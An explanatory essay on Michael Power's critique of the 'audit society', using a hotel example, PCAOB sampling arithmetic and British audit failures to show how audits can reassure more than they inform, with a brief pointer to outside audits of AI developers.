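# Auditing as a ritual of verification: the audit society critique and the auditing of AI

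## What does it mean to call an audit a ritual?

An audit is a check in which someone who did not do the work inspects limited evidence and gives an opinion on the whole. For most of the twentieth century, the word in Britain mainly meant the yearly check on a company's accounts. From the early 1980s, auditing spread to hospitals, universities, police forces and the environment. In the 1990s Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, argued that it had spread faster than the evidence that it worked. Power was a qualified accountant who had done audit work for one of the major firms. He made the case in a 1994 pamphlet, *The Audit Explosion*, in a book chapter the same year, and at length in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). He used "ritual of verification" to mean an audit that people value because it takes place, whatever it finds.

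### An owner, a manager and an auditor

Suppose a woman owns a hotel four hundred miles from her home, and a manager runs it for her. Each spring he sends her accounts of the hotel's income, spending and profit. She cannot watch the hotel all year to check the figures, and he has some reason to overstate the profit because his bonus depends on it. So an accountant with no stake in the hotel checks the accounts. She picks sixty of the nine thousand bookings, traces each one from the guest's bill to the bank statement, counts the wine in the cellar and asks who may sign cheques. She then writes a short letter saying that, in her opinion, the accounts give a fair picture.

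Economists call the owner a principal and the manager an agent, and they explain why both should want an audit. *There is no such thing as an audit society* (Maltby, 2007), a hostile reading of Power's 1994 chapter, summarises Watts and Zimmerman's 1983 version of the explanation. An owner who cannot check the manager's reports will distrust them, so the manager gains by having a third party vouch for him. Watts and Zimmerman found audits used for this purpose as far back as the merchant guilds of the fourteenth century. The word "audit" dates from that period, when an audit was a hearing at which people gave their accounts aloud. Documents replaced spoken testimony as business grew more complicated.

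The accountant's letter rests on two inferences that the owner cannot judge, one from sixty bookings to nine thousand and the other from pieces of paper to what happened in the hotel. She now has to trust the accountant instead of the manager, which may be an improvement. Power accepts that some mixture of trust and checking is unavoidable. Compernolle's *La société de l'audit*, a set of reading notes on the French translation of Power's book, reports his starting point that a society that tried to check everything would destroy itself, and one that ran on trust alone would not work either. The difficulty is choosing what to check, and how.

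Power avoided a strict definition of audit, on the ground that any definition smuggles in a view of what audits should be. He did name some features, which Compernolle lists: the auditor is independent of the matter under audit, uses some technique of checking, and states an opinion that rests on evidence about a definite object. The hotel accountant meets all of these. Several of her neighbours in the checking business do something else:

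- **Inspection** is a direct look at the work or the conditions in which people do it. A food-safety officer who opens the hotel's fridges and reads the thermometer is inspecting.
- **Evaluation** asks whether an activity achieved its purpose. A consultant who tries to find out whether the new spa brought in guests who would otherwise have stayed away is evaluating, and needs some idea of what would have happened without the spa.
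- **Certification** is a formal statement by an outside body that something meets a named standard, such as a certificate in the lobby for the hotel's fire-safety arrangements. An audit often comes before it, but the guest sees only the certificate.

In the 1980s and 1990s, much of what people called audit was closer to inspection or evaluation. Power thought this did not hurt his argument. In the 1994 chapter he wrote that "it matters less what different audit practices 'really' are" than how people use the idea of audit. Maltby calls this a tactical stroke, because it spares Power from having to say what the audit in "audit society" is, and she adds the example of a Scottish school project in which ten-year-olds carry out a "health audit" of their snacks. She has a point, since a long list of things called audits cannot prove that one practice has grown. Even so, the list can show that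 the name has become attractive, which is a large part of what Power set out to explain.

### How the word spread in Britain

Audits of company accounts entered British law in the second half of the nineteenth century, once the owners of large firms no longer ran them. By 1994 Power could name eight other kinds, including medical, data, intellectual property and environmental audits, and his 1997 book added teaching and technology audits. In hospitals, doctors reviewed samples of one another's cases against agreed standards of care. In universities, panels graded each department's research in a periodic Research Assessment Exercise. Companies hired consultants to examine how they handled waste and emissions.

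Two public bodies did much of the auditing in government. The National Audit Office, which Parliament established in 1983, audits central government departments on its behalf. It is supposed to stay out of politics by examining only how ministers pursue the goals Parliament has chosen, not the goals themselves. The Audit Commission, which began work the same year, covered local councils and police forces in England and Wales and later the National Health Service. In Power's account, as Compernolle reports it, the executive created the Commission to carry out its own reforms, mainly to restrain public spending, and the Commission regularly hired private accounting firms, which brought the habits of financial audit with them.

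Both bodies carried out value-for-money audits, which judge a public service by economy (what it spends), efficiency (what it produces for the money) and effectiveness (whether it achieves its aim). These criteria can conflict, since a cheaper service is often a worse one, and some are easier for an outsider to check than others. The hotel accountant could count the breakfasts and work out the cost of each in an afternoon, but would have no obvious way to measure whether the guests enjoyed their holiday. *Reforming auditing and risk management to improve governance*, LSE's summary of Power's research, reports his finding that value-for-money auditing, though meant to focus attention on outcomes, tended in practice to focus it on measurable outputs and cost.

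The hotel story fits these cases loosely. Once someone orders an audit of a hospital, the minister or the taxpayer becomes the absent owner, and the surgeon becomes the manager whose word is not enough. But the hotel has a profit figure, and accountants have had centuries to agree on how to calculate one. A hospital ward has no equivalent, so someone has to decide what counts as its performance before an auditor can check anything.

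In a 2000 essay looking back on the book, Power attributed the growth of auditing to three causes. One was new public management, a reform programme that brought business methods and market competition into public services. Its supporters wanted lower taxes, a smaller economic role for the state, and services that accounted for their spending. Ministers gave hospitals and schools more freedom to run themselves but still had to account for the money, and audit seemed to let them do both. In the 1994 chapter, Power called this "the shadow of hierarchy which saves the appearance of central control".

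Outside government, taxpayers, patients and shareholders added to this by demanding accountability from the people in charge, and in the 1990s the same demand reached company boards under the heading of corporate governance. The remaining cause, quality assurance, came from manufacturing. A firm writes down how it controls the quality of its products, and an outside body certifies that the firm has such a system and follows it. In line with this, regulators supervised the work less directly and relied more on organisations' own systems of control, which they or an auditor then checked. Power called this arrangement the control of control.

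These causes explain why people wanted more checking, but not quite why they got audits, when governments could have hired more inspectors or paid for more evaluations. Part of Power's answer is that audit is both a technique and an idea, and the idea is vague enough to be applied where the technique fits badly. The other part is that financial audit was old and respectable, and an organisation could gain some of that respectability by submitting to something of the same name. In the words of the 1994 chapter, "submission to audit establishes legitimacy regardless of the operational substance of audit". Cost probably mattered too, since reading a sample of records is cheaper than watching people work.

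This history is all British. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, lists "UK centrism" among the weaknesses critics have found in the original argument, though he had described the same explosion of auditing in North America.

### How much Power claimed

The thesis is easy to overstate. The publisher's summary of *The Audit Society* puts it moderately, saying that the new demands on audits "live uneasily with their operational capabilities".

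Governments and the public began to look to audits for assurance, meaning confidence in how well a hospital or university was doing. Auditors' techniques had developed around company accounts and depend heavily on the individual auditor's judgement. Nobody, including auditors, could say how much certainty a given amount of audit work provides. Before auditors could use these techniques elsewhere, organisations had to leave checkable records, a property Power calls auditability. Sometimes, to suit the audit, staff changed the first-order activity, which is Power's term for the teaching, nursing or other work itself. At other times they kept the paperwork separate and carried on as before. When an organisation collapsed soon after a clean audit, the usual response was to tighten the rules and audit more, and people seldom questioned the method itself.

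This chain can occur even when auditors are honest and audits are useful. Power questions how audits produce assurance but does not claim that they produce none. He also argues that they often, though not necessarily always, have unintended and harmful effects on the organisations that undergo them. He is more explicit about the benefits in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019), where he writes that accounting and auditing are "not inherently pathological" and may add to what an organisation values. For example, an organisation can profess a commitment to diversity or sustainability for years without anyone being able to tell what it has done. Requiring an account of that commitment makes it visible and allows people to act on it. Power therefore treats the damage that critics have documented as one side of a trade-off.

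Power's dealings with policymakers fit this reading. According to LSE, the House of Commons Treasury Committee named him after the banking crisis when it recommended that auditors use a graduated scale of concerns in their reports instead of a simple pass or fail. Jeremy Lonsdale, a director at the National Audit Office, said that several ideas from Power's book had shaped discussions with the Treasury about the audit of central government. A university has an interest in presenting its research as influential, but these examples still show Power trying to make audits more informative.

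The 1994 chapter is harsher than this. Power ends it by saying that in the audit society a reduction in auditing has become "literally unthinkable", and Maltby takes the whole piece to portray a deluded public and an audit profession that turns every failure to its own advantage. Readers therefore have some grounds for thinking that Power regards audits as a confidence trick. But Compernolle observes that Power argues mainly through examples and rhetoric, and that his examples come from regulations, institutions, textbooks and professional doctrine. These are good evidence of what people hoped for from audits, but they provide little evidence of how often audits find what they are meant to find. They therefore cannot show that all this auditing had no value, though they can support the charge that nobody had established its value.

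### Two senses of "ritual"

Power uses the word "ritual" more precisely than everyday English does, where calling something a ritual means calling it empty. His use covers two ideas.

In one sense, a ritual is an act that people value for being performed. The hotel owner might file the accountant's letter every spring without reading past the first line. She would be alarmed if no letter came, but neither she nor the bank that lends to the hotel on condition that it is audited would notice if the accountant had checked thirty bookings instead of sixty. Power wrote in 1994 that the public's perception that an activity takes place, while its substance stays out of sight, is an important source of legitimacy. His view is close to a line of sociology that goes back to Meyer and Rowan in 1977, who argued that organisations often adopt a practice because it makes them look rational and responsible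 to outsiders, and keep it up even if its benefits are doubtful. Power uses their language of "myths" of rational control. A myth in this sense is a belief that people share and rarely examine, and it may be true.

In the other sense, a ritual reaffirms an order that something has disturbed. Suppose a fatal fire at another hotel along the coast leads guests to ask questions, and the owner commissions a fire-safety audit. The auditor's report turns the fear into a list of items, each with a named person and a date. The manager works through the list, and the hotel goes back to normal with the same owner, manager and way of making money. Power had this in mind when he wrote that through audit new dangers "can be ritually purified and reconciled to existing managerial and economic practice". Maltby explains the passage by comparing the auditor to a priest, whose rite leaves managers comfortable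 with dangers they have only just discovered. Power himself used the word "comfort" for what an audit gives people, and he held that they can get it with or without good evidence.

Neither sense implies that the audit finds nothing. A wedding is a ritual and also changes the couple's legal position. The fire-safety auditor may discover a blocked exit, and the manager may unblock it. So pointing to one audit that caught a fraud, or to another that missed one, doesn't settle whether Power is right. To test his thesis, researchers could, at least in principle, study whether people's confidence in an audit rises and falls with the quality of the evidence behind it. If a careless audit would reassure the owner and the bank as much as a careful one, then the ritual is what reassures them. The claim about restoring order is harder to test, because an audit that really had removed the danger would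 also leave everyone calm and the hotel running as before.

In *Afterword Audit Society 2.0?*, Power (2022) begins to extend his argument to digital technology, writing of blurring boundaries between accounting, security and surveillance. The argument applies more directly to artificial intelligence. Laws passed in 2026 require or organise outside audits of the companies that develop AI systems. Much like the owner with the hotel manager, the public cannot watch these companies work and relies on somebody else's opinion of what they do.

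## How does an audit end up checking records of the work and not the work?

An accountant who wanted to be certain of a hotel's income would have to stand at the reception desk all year and watch every guest pay. That would probably cost the owner more than any fraud, so the accountant checks a sample of sixty bookings. Power begins his explanation of how audits drift away from the work with ordinary savings like this one. Each is sensible on its own, but he argued that together they leave the auditor reading documents about the organisation's own checks, and lead the organisation to judge its work by what those documents can record.

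### From the work to the controls

Most organisations already check themselves. Suppose a receptionist takes the hotel guests' payments, and every evening a bookkeeper who never handles cash compares the day's bookings with the money received and initials a sheet. Accountants call this an internal control. If it works, it covers all nine thousand bookings, and the accountant may learn more from an afternoon checking the bookkeeper's routine than from tracing another fifty bills.

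Auditing standards encourage the switch from checking the work to checking its records. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Under its standard on audits of internal control, *AS 2201*, an auditor who has enough evidence that the controls are reliable can ordinarily do less of the other audit work needed for an opinion on the accounts.

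Outside finance, auditors have another reason to prefer checking controls, because they often lack the expertise to judge the work. An accountant who audits a hospital cannot tell whether a surgeon chose the right operation, but she can find out whether a committee reviews operations, how often it meets and whether anyone acts on its findings. Committees, minutes and action lists look much the same in a hospital, a university and a police force, so she can audit all three without learning medicine or policing.

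In what Power calls the control of control, a committee monitors the surgeons and the auditor monitors the committee. This suits a minister, who can demand good surgery without having to define it. It also adds a step to the auditor's reasoning, because she has to infer from a well-run committee that the operations went well.

### Controls that leave a record

An auditor usually arrives after the work is done, so she needs controls that have left a record. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, states that sampling generally does not suit controls that produce no documentary evidence. Under the standard, an auditor who finds no way to test a sampled item, perhaps because the document is missing, should ordinarily count it as a failure of the control.

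Suppose the senior nurses on two wards both check every patient's medicines each evening, but only one of them signs a form. An auditor who goes through the files in March will credit only that nurse's ward with a control, because the files don't let her tell an unrecorded check from one that was never made. The auditor could question the second nurse or watch her for an evening, but would learn little about the rest of the year. If the second nurse wants credit for her work, she will have to start signing forms.

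Power argued in his 1996 essay *Making Things Auditable* that nothing is auditable by nature and that people have to make it so. Auditors need others to accept their methods as a proper way of finding things out. Someone also has to arrange the organisation so that there is material to apply those methods to.

*Processes of auditability in sustainability assurance*, a study of the people who vouch for companies' environmental and social reports, shows how auditors gain acceptance in a new field. Some of these people had no background in financial audit. They reached their conclusions by intuition, then justified them with the structured methods of financial auditors, which gave the conclusions authority.

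Assessors of university research grade lists of publications because they cannot observe the thinking behind them, so departments have to produce those lists. More recently, as Power noted in 2019, British universities have also had to report on the social and economic impact of their research. Universities had influenced the outside world for centuries without keeping records of that influence, but now they have to collect evidence of it.

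Power's 2019 article traces the audit society to the way organisations prepare for audit. They build control systems and reporting structures that outsiders can inspect, and they change themselves "in order to be ready for audit". This produces an audit trail, a chain of documents that lets an auditor work back from a reported figure to the event behind it. Power was partly repairing his earlier argument. In his 2024 retrospect, he lists among its weaknesses that he had described a logic of auditability without a theory of the mechanism that sustains its effects.

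### When the record defines the performance

Records also affect what people in an organisation can consider. Power cites the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood's 1992 point about the cost of patient care. Health economists had promoted the concept, but hospital managers could not use it as a fact about their own hospitals until accountants calculated the figure. Managers could then compare two wards by cost, but they could not compare them by how kindly the nurses treated patients unless someone had calculated a figure for that too.

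Value-for-money audits drift towards cost for a similar reason. An auditor can find a clinic's spending in its ledger. To judge how effective the clinic is, she would need to know what would have happened to its patients without it, and finding out may take years and require a comparison group. She might also have to choose between doctors who disagree about what the clinic is for. The number of patients treated is available immediately, so she can easily end up using it in place of the result.

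Power gave child care as another example, where people judged quality by inputs. An inspector can measure a nursery's floor, count the staff and check their qualifications in a morning. Finding out whether the children are happy and learning to talk takes much longer, and two competent observers might disagree. Inputs are a reasonable place to start, since a nursery with one adult for thirty toddlers is almost certainly bad. But a nursery can have plenty of qualified staff who ignore the children.

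Quality assurance went further by making the organisation's own management the thing to be checked. Power described it as a loop in which managers set objectives, choose measures of progress, monitor the results and use what they learn to revise the objectives or the work. Every stage produces records. An auditor can confirm that the objectives exist, that someone collects the measurements and that they were discussed at a meeting, without judging whether the objectives were any good.

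Two British Standards Institution standards allowed an outside body to certify this loop. BS 5750, on quality management, was published in 1979, and BS 7750, on environmental management, in 1992. BS 5750 required a firm to have documented procedures for controlling quality, to follow them and to correct its mistakes, but it did not set the quality of the product. A hotel could decide that toast should reach the table within forty minutes, record every delivery time, investigate any delivery that took longer, and be certified even if the toast was always cold.

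BS 7750 had the same design. A firm had to adopt an environmental policy, set targets, assign responsibilities and audit its own progress. It also had to keep track of the laws that applied to it and commit to improvement. But the standard set no limit on emissions, so two factories that polluted very different amounts could both hold the certificate. International standards later replaced both documents and kept the approach, which also appears in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems.

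It makes sense to write a standard this way because no committee could set one level of quality for toast, ball bearings and legal advice. BS 5750 grew out of standards for military suppliers. A buyer of ball bearings had a contract that specified their size and hardness, but lacked confidence that the ten-thousandth bearing would match the first, and a certified system offered some. The certificate is much less useful to a hotel guest who has no specification for toast and takes "quality assured" to mean that the breakfast is good.

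### Why a checklist also protects the auditor

Auditors prefer documents partly because they may later have to defend their work. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, a court or regulator will ask whether the auditor was negligent. They can't observe how much assurance she had obtained, but they can look at her file. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1101* (2010), the American standard on audit risk, auditors obtain reasonable assurance by applying "due professional care", which includes gathering sufficient appropriate evidence. An auditor who followed a written programme, ticked each step and kept the worksheets can show that she took care, even if her opinion turned out to be wrong.

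Suppose the hotel accountant notices that the manager has not taken a holiday in six years. Experienced auditors worry about this because someone hiding a theft often cannot let a colleague take over for a fortnight. If the accountant investigates and finds nothing, she has spent unpaid hours on something the audit programme did not require. If she ignores it and the manager turns out to be a thief, her file still shows that she traced sixty bookings correctly. A checklist therefore gives her some incentive to check only what is on it.

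Checklists are also useful because they stop a tired junior from skipping the wine cellar and let a colleague review what she did. The PCAOB also leaves much to the auditor's judgement, at every stage from planning the sample to interpreting it. Power argued that the audit itself has to be auditable. The firm's reviewers and the regulator's inspectors were not in the hotel either, so they examine the accountant's records much as she examined the bookkeeper's.

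### The arithmetic of relying on controls

Financial auditors have a formula for how far confidence in an organisation's controls can replace direct checking:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a clean opinion on accounts that contain a material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who use them. The PCAOB defines inherent risk as how susceptible the accounts are to such a misstatement before considering controls. Control risk is the chance that the organisation's controls fail to prevent the misstatement or catch it in time, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's procedures also miss it. The sampling standard splits detection risk between two kinds of procedure: broad comparisons, such as this year's income against last year's, and tests on individual items. The example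 below leaves out the comparisons.

In a constructed example using the hotel, the accountant will accept an audit risk of 5%. She sets inherent risk at 1, which means she assumes that without controls the bookings would contain serious errors. She will tolerate errors in up to 5% of bookings.

First she places no reliance on the bookkeeper, so control risk is also 1. Detection risk must then be 0.05 ÷ (1 × 1), or 5%. If 5% of the bookings are wrong, a booking picked at random has a 95% chance of being right, and the chance that *n* such bookings are all right is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. She needs a sample large enough to bring that chance down to 5%:

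n = ln(detection risk) / ln(1 − error rate) = ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

She therefore checks 59 bookings. If all of them are correct, she can accept the whole set at the risk she chose. In a similar PCAOB example for tests of controls, an auditor finds no failures among sixty items and concludes that the true failure rate is acceptably unlikely to exceed 5%. The total number of bookings hardly matters, and she would still need to check about 59 if there were ninety thousand instead of nine thousand.

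Now suppose she decides that the bookkeeper's evening check would catch serious errors nine times out of ten. Control risk falls to 0.10, and the detection risk she can allow rises to 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 50%. The formula gives ln(0.5) / ln(0.95) = 13.5, so checking 14 bookings is enough.

But the bookkeeper has been initialling the sheets without reading them, so control risk was 1 all along and the sample of 14 was the only protection. If 5% of all the bookings are wrong, the chance that 14 sampled bookings all look correct is 49%, or 50% before the sample size is rounded up to a whole booking. The accountant believes she is running a risk of one in twenty when it is about one in two, and her letter to the owner is the same as it would be if the bookkeeper had read the sheets.

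| Control risk she assumes | Detection risk she allows | Bookings she checks | True audit risk if the controls do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 59 | 5% |
| 50% | 10% | 45 | 10% |
| 30% | 17% | 35 | 17% |
| 10% | 50% | 14 | 49% |

The accountant may not guess the 10%. Under AS 1101, an auditor who wants to rely on controls needs evidence from testing them. She might pull sixty of the bookkeeper's evening sheets and find initials on every one. In a small hotel this saves no work, because checking sixty sheets and fourteen bookings takes more effort than checking fifty-nine bookings. The method saves work when one control supports many figures in the accounts, as it often does in a large company.

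The sixty sheets are good evidence that the bookkeeper signs sheets, but weaker evidence that she catches errors. PCAOB warns that failing to follow a control doesn't always produce an error, since a payment without the required approval may still be proper. More importantly here, a sheet can also be initialed and still be wrong. The accountant has to use her judgement to get from "the control took place" to "the control works nine times out of ten". The calculation is exact only once she has supplied this figure for control risk, which nobody has measured. A table in the sampling standard labels the figure the auditor's "subjective assessment", and PCAOB adds that the model leaves out some factors that affect the risks.

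Relying more on other checks can remove the need for a sample. Suppose the accountant also compares the hotel's income with last year's and thinks the comparison would expose a serious error half the time. Multiplying 1 by 0.10 and by 0.50 gives 0.05, so she meets her target without opening any bookings. PCAOB's table marks this combination as one that may not need a test of individual items. But under PCAOB's *Auditing Standard 13*, an auditor who has identified a significant risk should still perform tests of details that respond specifically to it.

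An auditor who trusts the controls checks a smaller sample, which also makes her less likely to discover that they have failed. The PCAOB expects her to reconsider her view of the controls if she finds more errors than she planned for. If 5% of bookings contain errors, the hotel accountant has a 95% chance of finding at least one when she checks 59 bookings. If she trusts the bookkeeper and checks only 14, the chance falls to 51%.

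If a guest paid cash and the receptionist never entered the booking, the accountant would not discover the omission even by checking all nine thousand bookings. The accountant would have to start somewhere else, perhaps with the laundry's count of sheets. The PCAOB calls the risk of missing such omissions nonsampling risk and gives a similar example, in which an auditor who confirms the debts a company has recorded cannot discover the debts it left out. Even the standard's formula relies on a control of control, because it assumes that the audit firm's own quality controls make this risk negligible.

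Software can now read every recorded transaction, which removes sampling uncertainty, but the records still depend on the people who keep them. If a hotel manager leaves a guest who paid cash out of the database, an accountant whose program reads all nine thousand bookings will still have no record of that guest. Power (2026) warns in *Auditability in the digital age* that an audit could become one more app attached to the auditee's systems, with evidence that is no longer independent of them.

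### When checking the controls is enough

The defence of systems audits is that auditors can often reliably infer outcomes from controls. Suppose the hotel's software will not issue a room key until the bank confirms payment. The accountant tries to get a key without paying, and fails. She checks that nobody changed the program during the year and that reception has no spare keys. She now has better evidence about nine thousand bookings than she would get from tracing a sample of sixty bills, which would take more work. She also has some reason to expect next year's bookings to be sound.

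The example works because the control largely determines the outcome and the accountant tested the control itself. The bookkeeper's initials meet neither condition, but the accountant could test the comparison they are supposed to record. She could repeat it for several evenings and see whether her results match. With the owner's permission, she could also put some false bookings into the system and count how many the bookkeeper catches. If the bookkeeper catches eighteen out of twenty, a control risk of 10% has some basis, although twenty trials leave a wide margin of error. If the bookkeeper catches only two, the accountant should go back to checking 59 bookings or more.

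Researchers could test the inference across many organisations. They could take a random sample of audits in which the auditor relied on controls, check every underlying transaction, and see whether serious errors occurred about as often as the auditors had estimated. They could also check whether departments with better-rated controls made fewer errors. For certified management systems, they could compare defects or emissions, rather than paperwork, before and after certification. They would need to include similar firms that did not seek certification, because well-run firms may be more likely to apply.

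All of these tests need a measure of the outcome that does not come from the control system. Financial auditors often have one, because a bank keeps its own record of what the hotel received. A hospital can count deaths and infections, although it must allow for how ill its patients were when they arrived. Nursery inspectors turned to staff numbers and procedures because they had no agreed measure of good care, and without one they cannot easily find out whether the procedures produce good care. Power's argument is therefore stronger for nurseries than for payrolls, where an auditor who doubts the controls can ask the bank what it paid and the staff what they received.

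## Why does an audit reassure people even when it finds out little?

The hotel owner gets a letter from the accountant but never sees the worksheets. Reading the letter makes her worry less about the manager, whether or not the accountant checked carefully. Power called this relief comfort. Auditors have to feel comfort themselves before they sign, so researchers have studied it by watching and interviewing them.

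### How comfort passes from the junior to the public

Brian Pentland, who studies how organisations work, observed audit teams and interviewed auditors for *Getting Comfortable with the Numbers* (1993). The auditors often described their work in terms of comfort. As Spira summarises his argument in *The role of the audit committee within the UK framework* (1998), auditors give comfort to people whom managers could harm with mistaken, self-interested or fraudulent statements. Auditors are uneasy about a client's figures at first. Their procedures remove the unease, often without changing the figures, and Pentland compared the procedures to rites of purification.

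In a large audit, nobody sees everything. A junior auditor traces the bookings and initials a worksheet. A senior reads the worksheets, asks about anything odd and initials them too. A manager reviews the senior's summary, and the partner reads the manager's conclusions, perhaps opens a few files, and signs. The partner therefore depends heavily on how sure the manager seems. Pentland found that comfort grew out of repeated dealings among team members. The signed opinion then turned this shared feeling into a public fact that investors could use without meeting the team.

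Each step of an audit can lose information. Suppose a junior auditor misses half of the serious errors in a set of records. If the senior and the manager each redo her work and miss half of the remaining errors, one error in eight gets through. If they only check that she initialled every sheet, half get through. The file has three sets of initials in both cases, so the initials don't show how thoroughly the work was reviewed.

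Pentland also treated "gut feel" as an emotional resource that auditors draw on. Gut feel can be a response to real evidence, as when an experienced auditor is uneasy about a manager who never takes a holiday, but the reader of the audit opinion cannot check it. Power (2003), in *Auditing and the production of legitimacy*, distinguished the orderly front stage of an audit, with its standards and working papers, from a "messy backstage".

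Maroun and Duboisée de Ricquebourg (2023), in *How auditors identify and report key audit matters*, used this distinction in interviews with 42 senior staff at large and mid-sized audit firms. They asked about a rule meant to make audit reports more informative, which requires auditors to describe the issues that mattered most in that year's audit. Templates and colleagues' examples pushed the auditors towards similar procedures, but behind the scenes the people in charge of each audit used their own judgement to adjust the routine. Readers could not tell from the report how good that judgement was.

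Comfort may also arrive later than Pentland's account suggests. Smith School of Business' *Fear and auditing* describes a study in which researchers observed and interviewed 44 professionals in the French branch of a large audit firm. They saw few signs of comfort until the end of an audit, and before that the auditors often had to work to manage their fear. Fear could make an auditor look harder or make her want to finish, but her clients' investors see only her final opinion.

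Inside the company, reassurance comes through the audit committee, a group of mostly non-executive directors who oversee the accounts and the audit. Spira interviewed people involved in these committees at large British companies. The members questioned the finance director and the internal auditor, then reassured the main board. Answers such as "It's all under control" could satisfy them. One internal auditor told Spira that he had identified both the problem and the solution for the committee. An earlier survey had found that committees met for an average of seven hours a year, so they could hardly have discovered much on their own. Spira also cites a 1994 study in which bankers lent more readily to companies when they believed that an audit committee protected the auditor's independence. Companies therefore gained something from having a committee, whether or not it asked searching questions.

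The auditor's name can also reassure people. Deloitte, one of the largest accounting firms, scrutinises the voting for the British film awards. *And the BAFTA goes to*, a study based on 36 interviews with voters, sponsors, winners and others, concludes that the firm gives a very convincing impression of trust and assurance. It suggests that the performance may work especially well because the firm is famous. Votes are easy to count, and Deloitte may well count them perfectly, but an unknown firm could be just as accurate and still reassure the audience less.

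### Who gains from the expectations gap?

The expectations gap is auditors' term for the difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what auditors say they do. It became a political issue in Britain after Patisserie Valerie, a chain of cafés, disclosed an alleged fraud in 2018 and collapsed a few months later. Grant Thornton had audited the company since 2006. According to London Business School's *Finance for Non-Finance Executives*, the firm said in its last report before the collapse that there were no material errors. It mentioned that managers might override the company's controls and that this could have a large effect on the accounts, but did not treat the risk as a key concern.

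At a parliamentary hearing in early 2019, a Grant Thornton partner told MPs that auditors were not looking for fraud. Left Foot Forward's *We are not looking for fraud* (2019) contrasted this with the British auditing standard, which makes the auditor responsible for reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, "whether caused by fraud or error". It also quoted a judge who said in 1958 that an auditor need not suspect dishonesty but must have an inquiring mind and check for mistakes and "downright untruths". The standard therefore gave the public a reason to expect some protection from fraud, although an honest auditor can give "reasonable" assurance and still miss a well-hidden fraud.

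Power argued that auditors and regulators both benefit from the gap between what the public thinks an audit does and what it actually does, so neither has much reason to explain how little an audit might detect. While nothing goes wrong, auditors earn fees and standing from a service the public overestimates. After a collapse, they can point to their standards, which commit them to less than the public assumed. Regulators can say that a bank or pension fund has audited accounts, which makes it look as if someone has the matter under control and costs far less than sending in their own inspectors.

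This claim is about incentives and doesn't require anyone to have planned the gap. It is also incomplete, because the gap costs auditors money when disappointed investors sue them. Since 1993, British audit reports have spelled out the separate responsibilities of directors and auditors, which would be odd for auditors to accept if they wanted the public to stay confused. They may want people to think highly of audits in general while believing that auditors have only limited obligations to any particular investor.

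### How audit outlives its failures

In July 1991 the Bank of England and other regulators closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) because of fraud throughout its worldwide business. Price Waterhouse had signed its accounts for years. That November the publisher Robert Maxwell died, and investigators found that more than £400 million was missing from his companies' pension funds. Coopers & Lybrand Deloitte had audited most of Maxwell's companies.

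Britain responded with more auditing. A public inquiry into BCCI recommended a legal duty for auditors to report serious concerns to a bank's regulator, and the government introduced one in 1994. Parliament placed a similar duty on the auditors of pension schemes in 1995. The profession's standard-setters issued more detailed guidance, including a new standard on fraud. The Cadbury Committee on corporate governance, which was already at work when both scandals broke, recommended in 1992 that listed companies have audit committees. As Spira observes, there was little evidence that these committees protected shareholders. The two audit firms merged in 1998 to form PwC, which is still one of the four largest audit firms in the world.

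Power thought that responses like these protected the idea of audit. Investigators could blame a dishonest manager, a careless auditor or a missing rule, and each has an obvious remedy that leaves the method unchanged. Auditors promise only reasonable assurance, which allows for some failures, so no single collapse can prove the promise false. If an audit deters a fraud, nobody hears about it, so supporters of auditing can always suggest that things would have been worse without it. In his later work on audit trails, Power conceded that theories of legitimacy are better at explaining why organisations adopt doubtful practices than why those practices keep growing under criticism.

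More auditing may also be the right response, just as a town whose fire engine arrives late can sensibly buy a second one. The BCCI case offers some support for this. The Bank of England asked Price Waterhouse to investigate, and the firm's report led to BCCI's closure. With a specific suspicion to pursue, the auditor found fraud that its annual audits had not stopped. The duty to report to regulators at least addressed a real problem, since auditors could otherwise tell only the client about their doubts.

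The BCCI and Maxwell cases also can't show how often audits fail, because they became famous for failed audits, and sound banks with sound accounts don't become the subject of inquiry reports. Power lists a tendency to "sample on the dependent variable" among the criticisms of his thesis, meaning that he chose cases that already had the result he wanted to explain. To decide whether the 1990s reforms improved audits or only restored confidence, someone would have to find out whether a bank like BCCI became more likely to fail its audit after them.

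### Who audits the auditor?

An owner hires an accountant because she doubts the manager. If she also doubts the accountant, she can hire someone to check the accountant's work, but she may have the same doubt about that person. Power saw this regress as a weakness in any attempt to replace trust with checking, because the checking has to stop somewhere, and whoever relies on it has to trust the last checker.

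In the United States, company managers answer to auditors, and the PCAOB inspects the auditors. Bloxham (2015), in *Here's why you can't trust a company's financials*, reported that in more than one in four of the audits they inspected, PCAOB inspectors found that the auditors had not done enough work to support their opinions. The inspectors concentrate on riskier audits, so the share for all audits was probably lower, and accounts can be right even when the auditor has not done the work. Still, investors had taken comfort from those opinions without knowing which ones were poorly supported.

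The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the PCAOB. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, audits the SEC's accounts, and a private accounting firm audits the GAO's. In British companies, Spira found a shorter loop, in which the audit committee took comfort from the finance director, who was responsible for the accounts the committee was meant to oversee.

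Checking is still useful despite the regress. The PCAOB found those weak audits because it examined the files, and firms that expect an inspection have a reason to do the work. An extra layer of checking helps less when the checkers only read the records of the layer below, because they miss whatever those records leave out.

### Comfort without information

A hypothetical example shows how an audit can reassure people much more than it informs them. Suppose 800 of 1,000 firms are sound, and investors cannot tell which. Before any audit, they should be 80% confident that a firm picked at random is sound.

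A lenient audit passes 98% of the sound firms and 95% of the unsound ones. That makes 784 sound firms and 190 unsound firms with a clean opinion, so the chance that a passed firm is sound is:

784 / (784 + 190) = 80.5%

The audit has raised justified confidence that a firm is sound by half a percentage point. A strict audit also passes 98% of the 800 sound firms, but only 20% of the 200 unsound ones. With 784 sound firms and 40 unsound firms passing, the chance that a firm that passes is sound rises to 784 / 824, or about 95%.

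| | Lenient audit | Strict audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sound firms that pass | 784 of 800 | 784 of 800 |
| Unsound firms that pass | 190 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Chance that a passed firm is sound | 80.5% | 95.1% |
| Chance that a failed firm is unsound | 38% | 91% |

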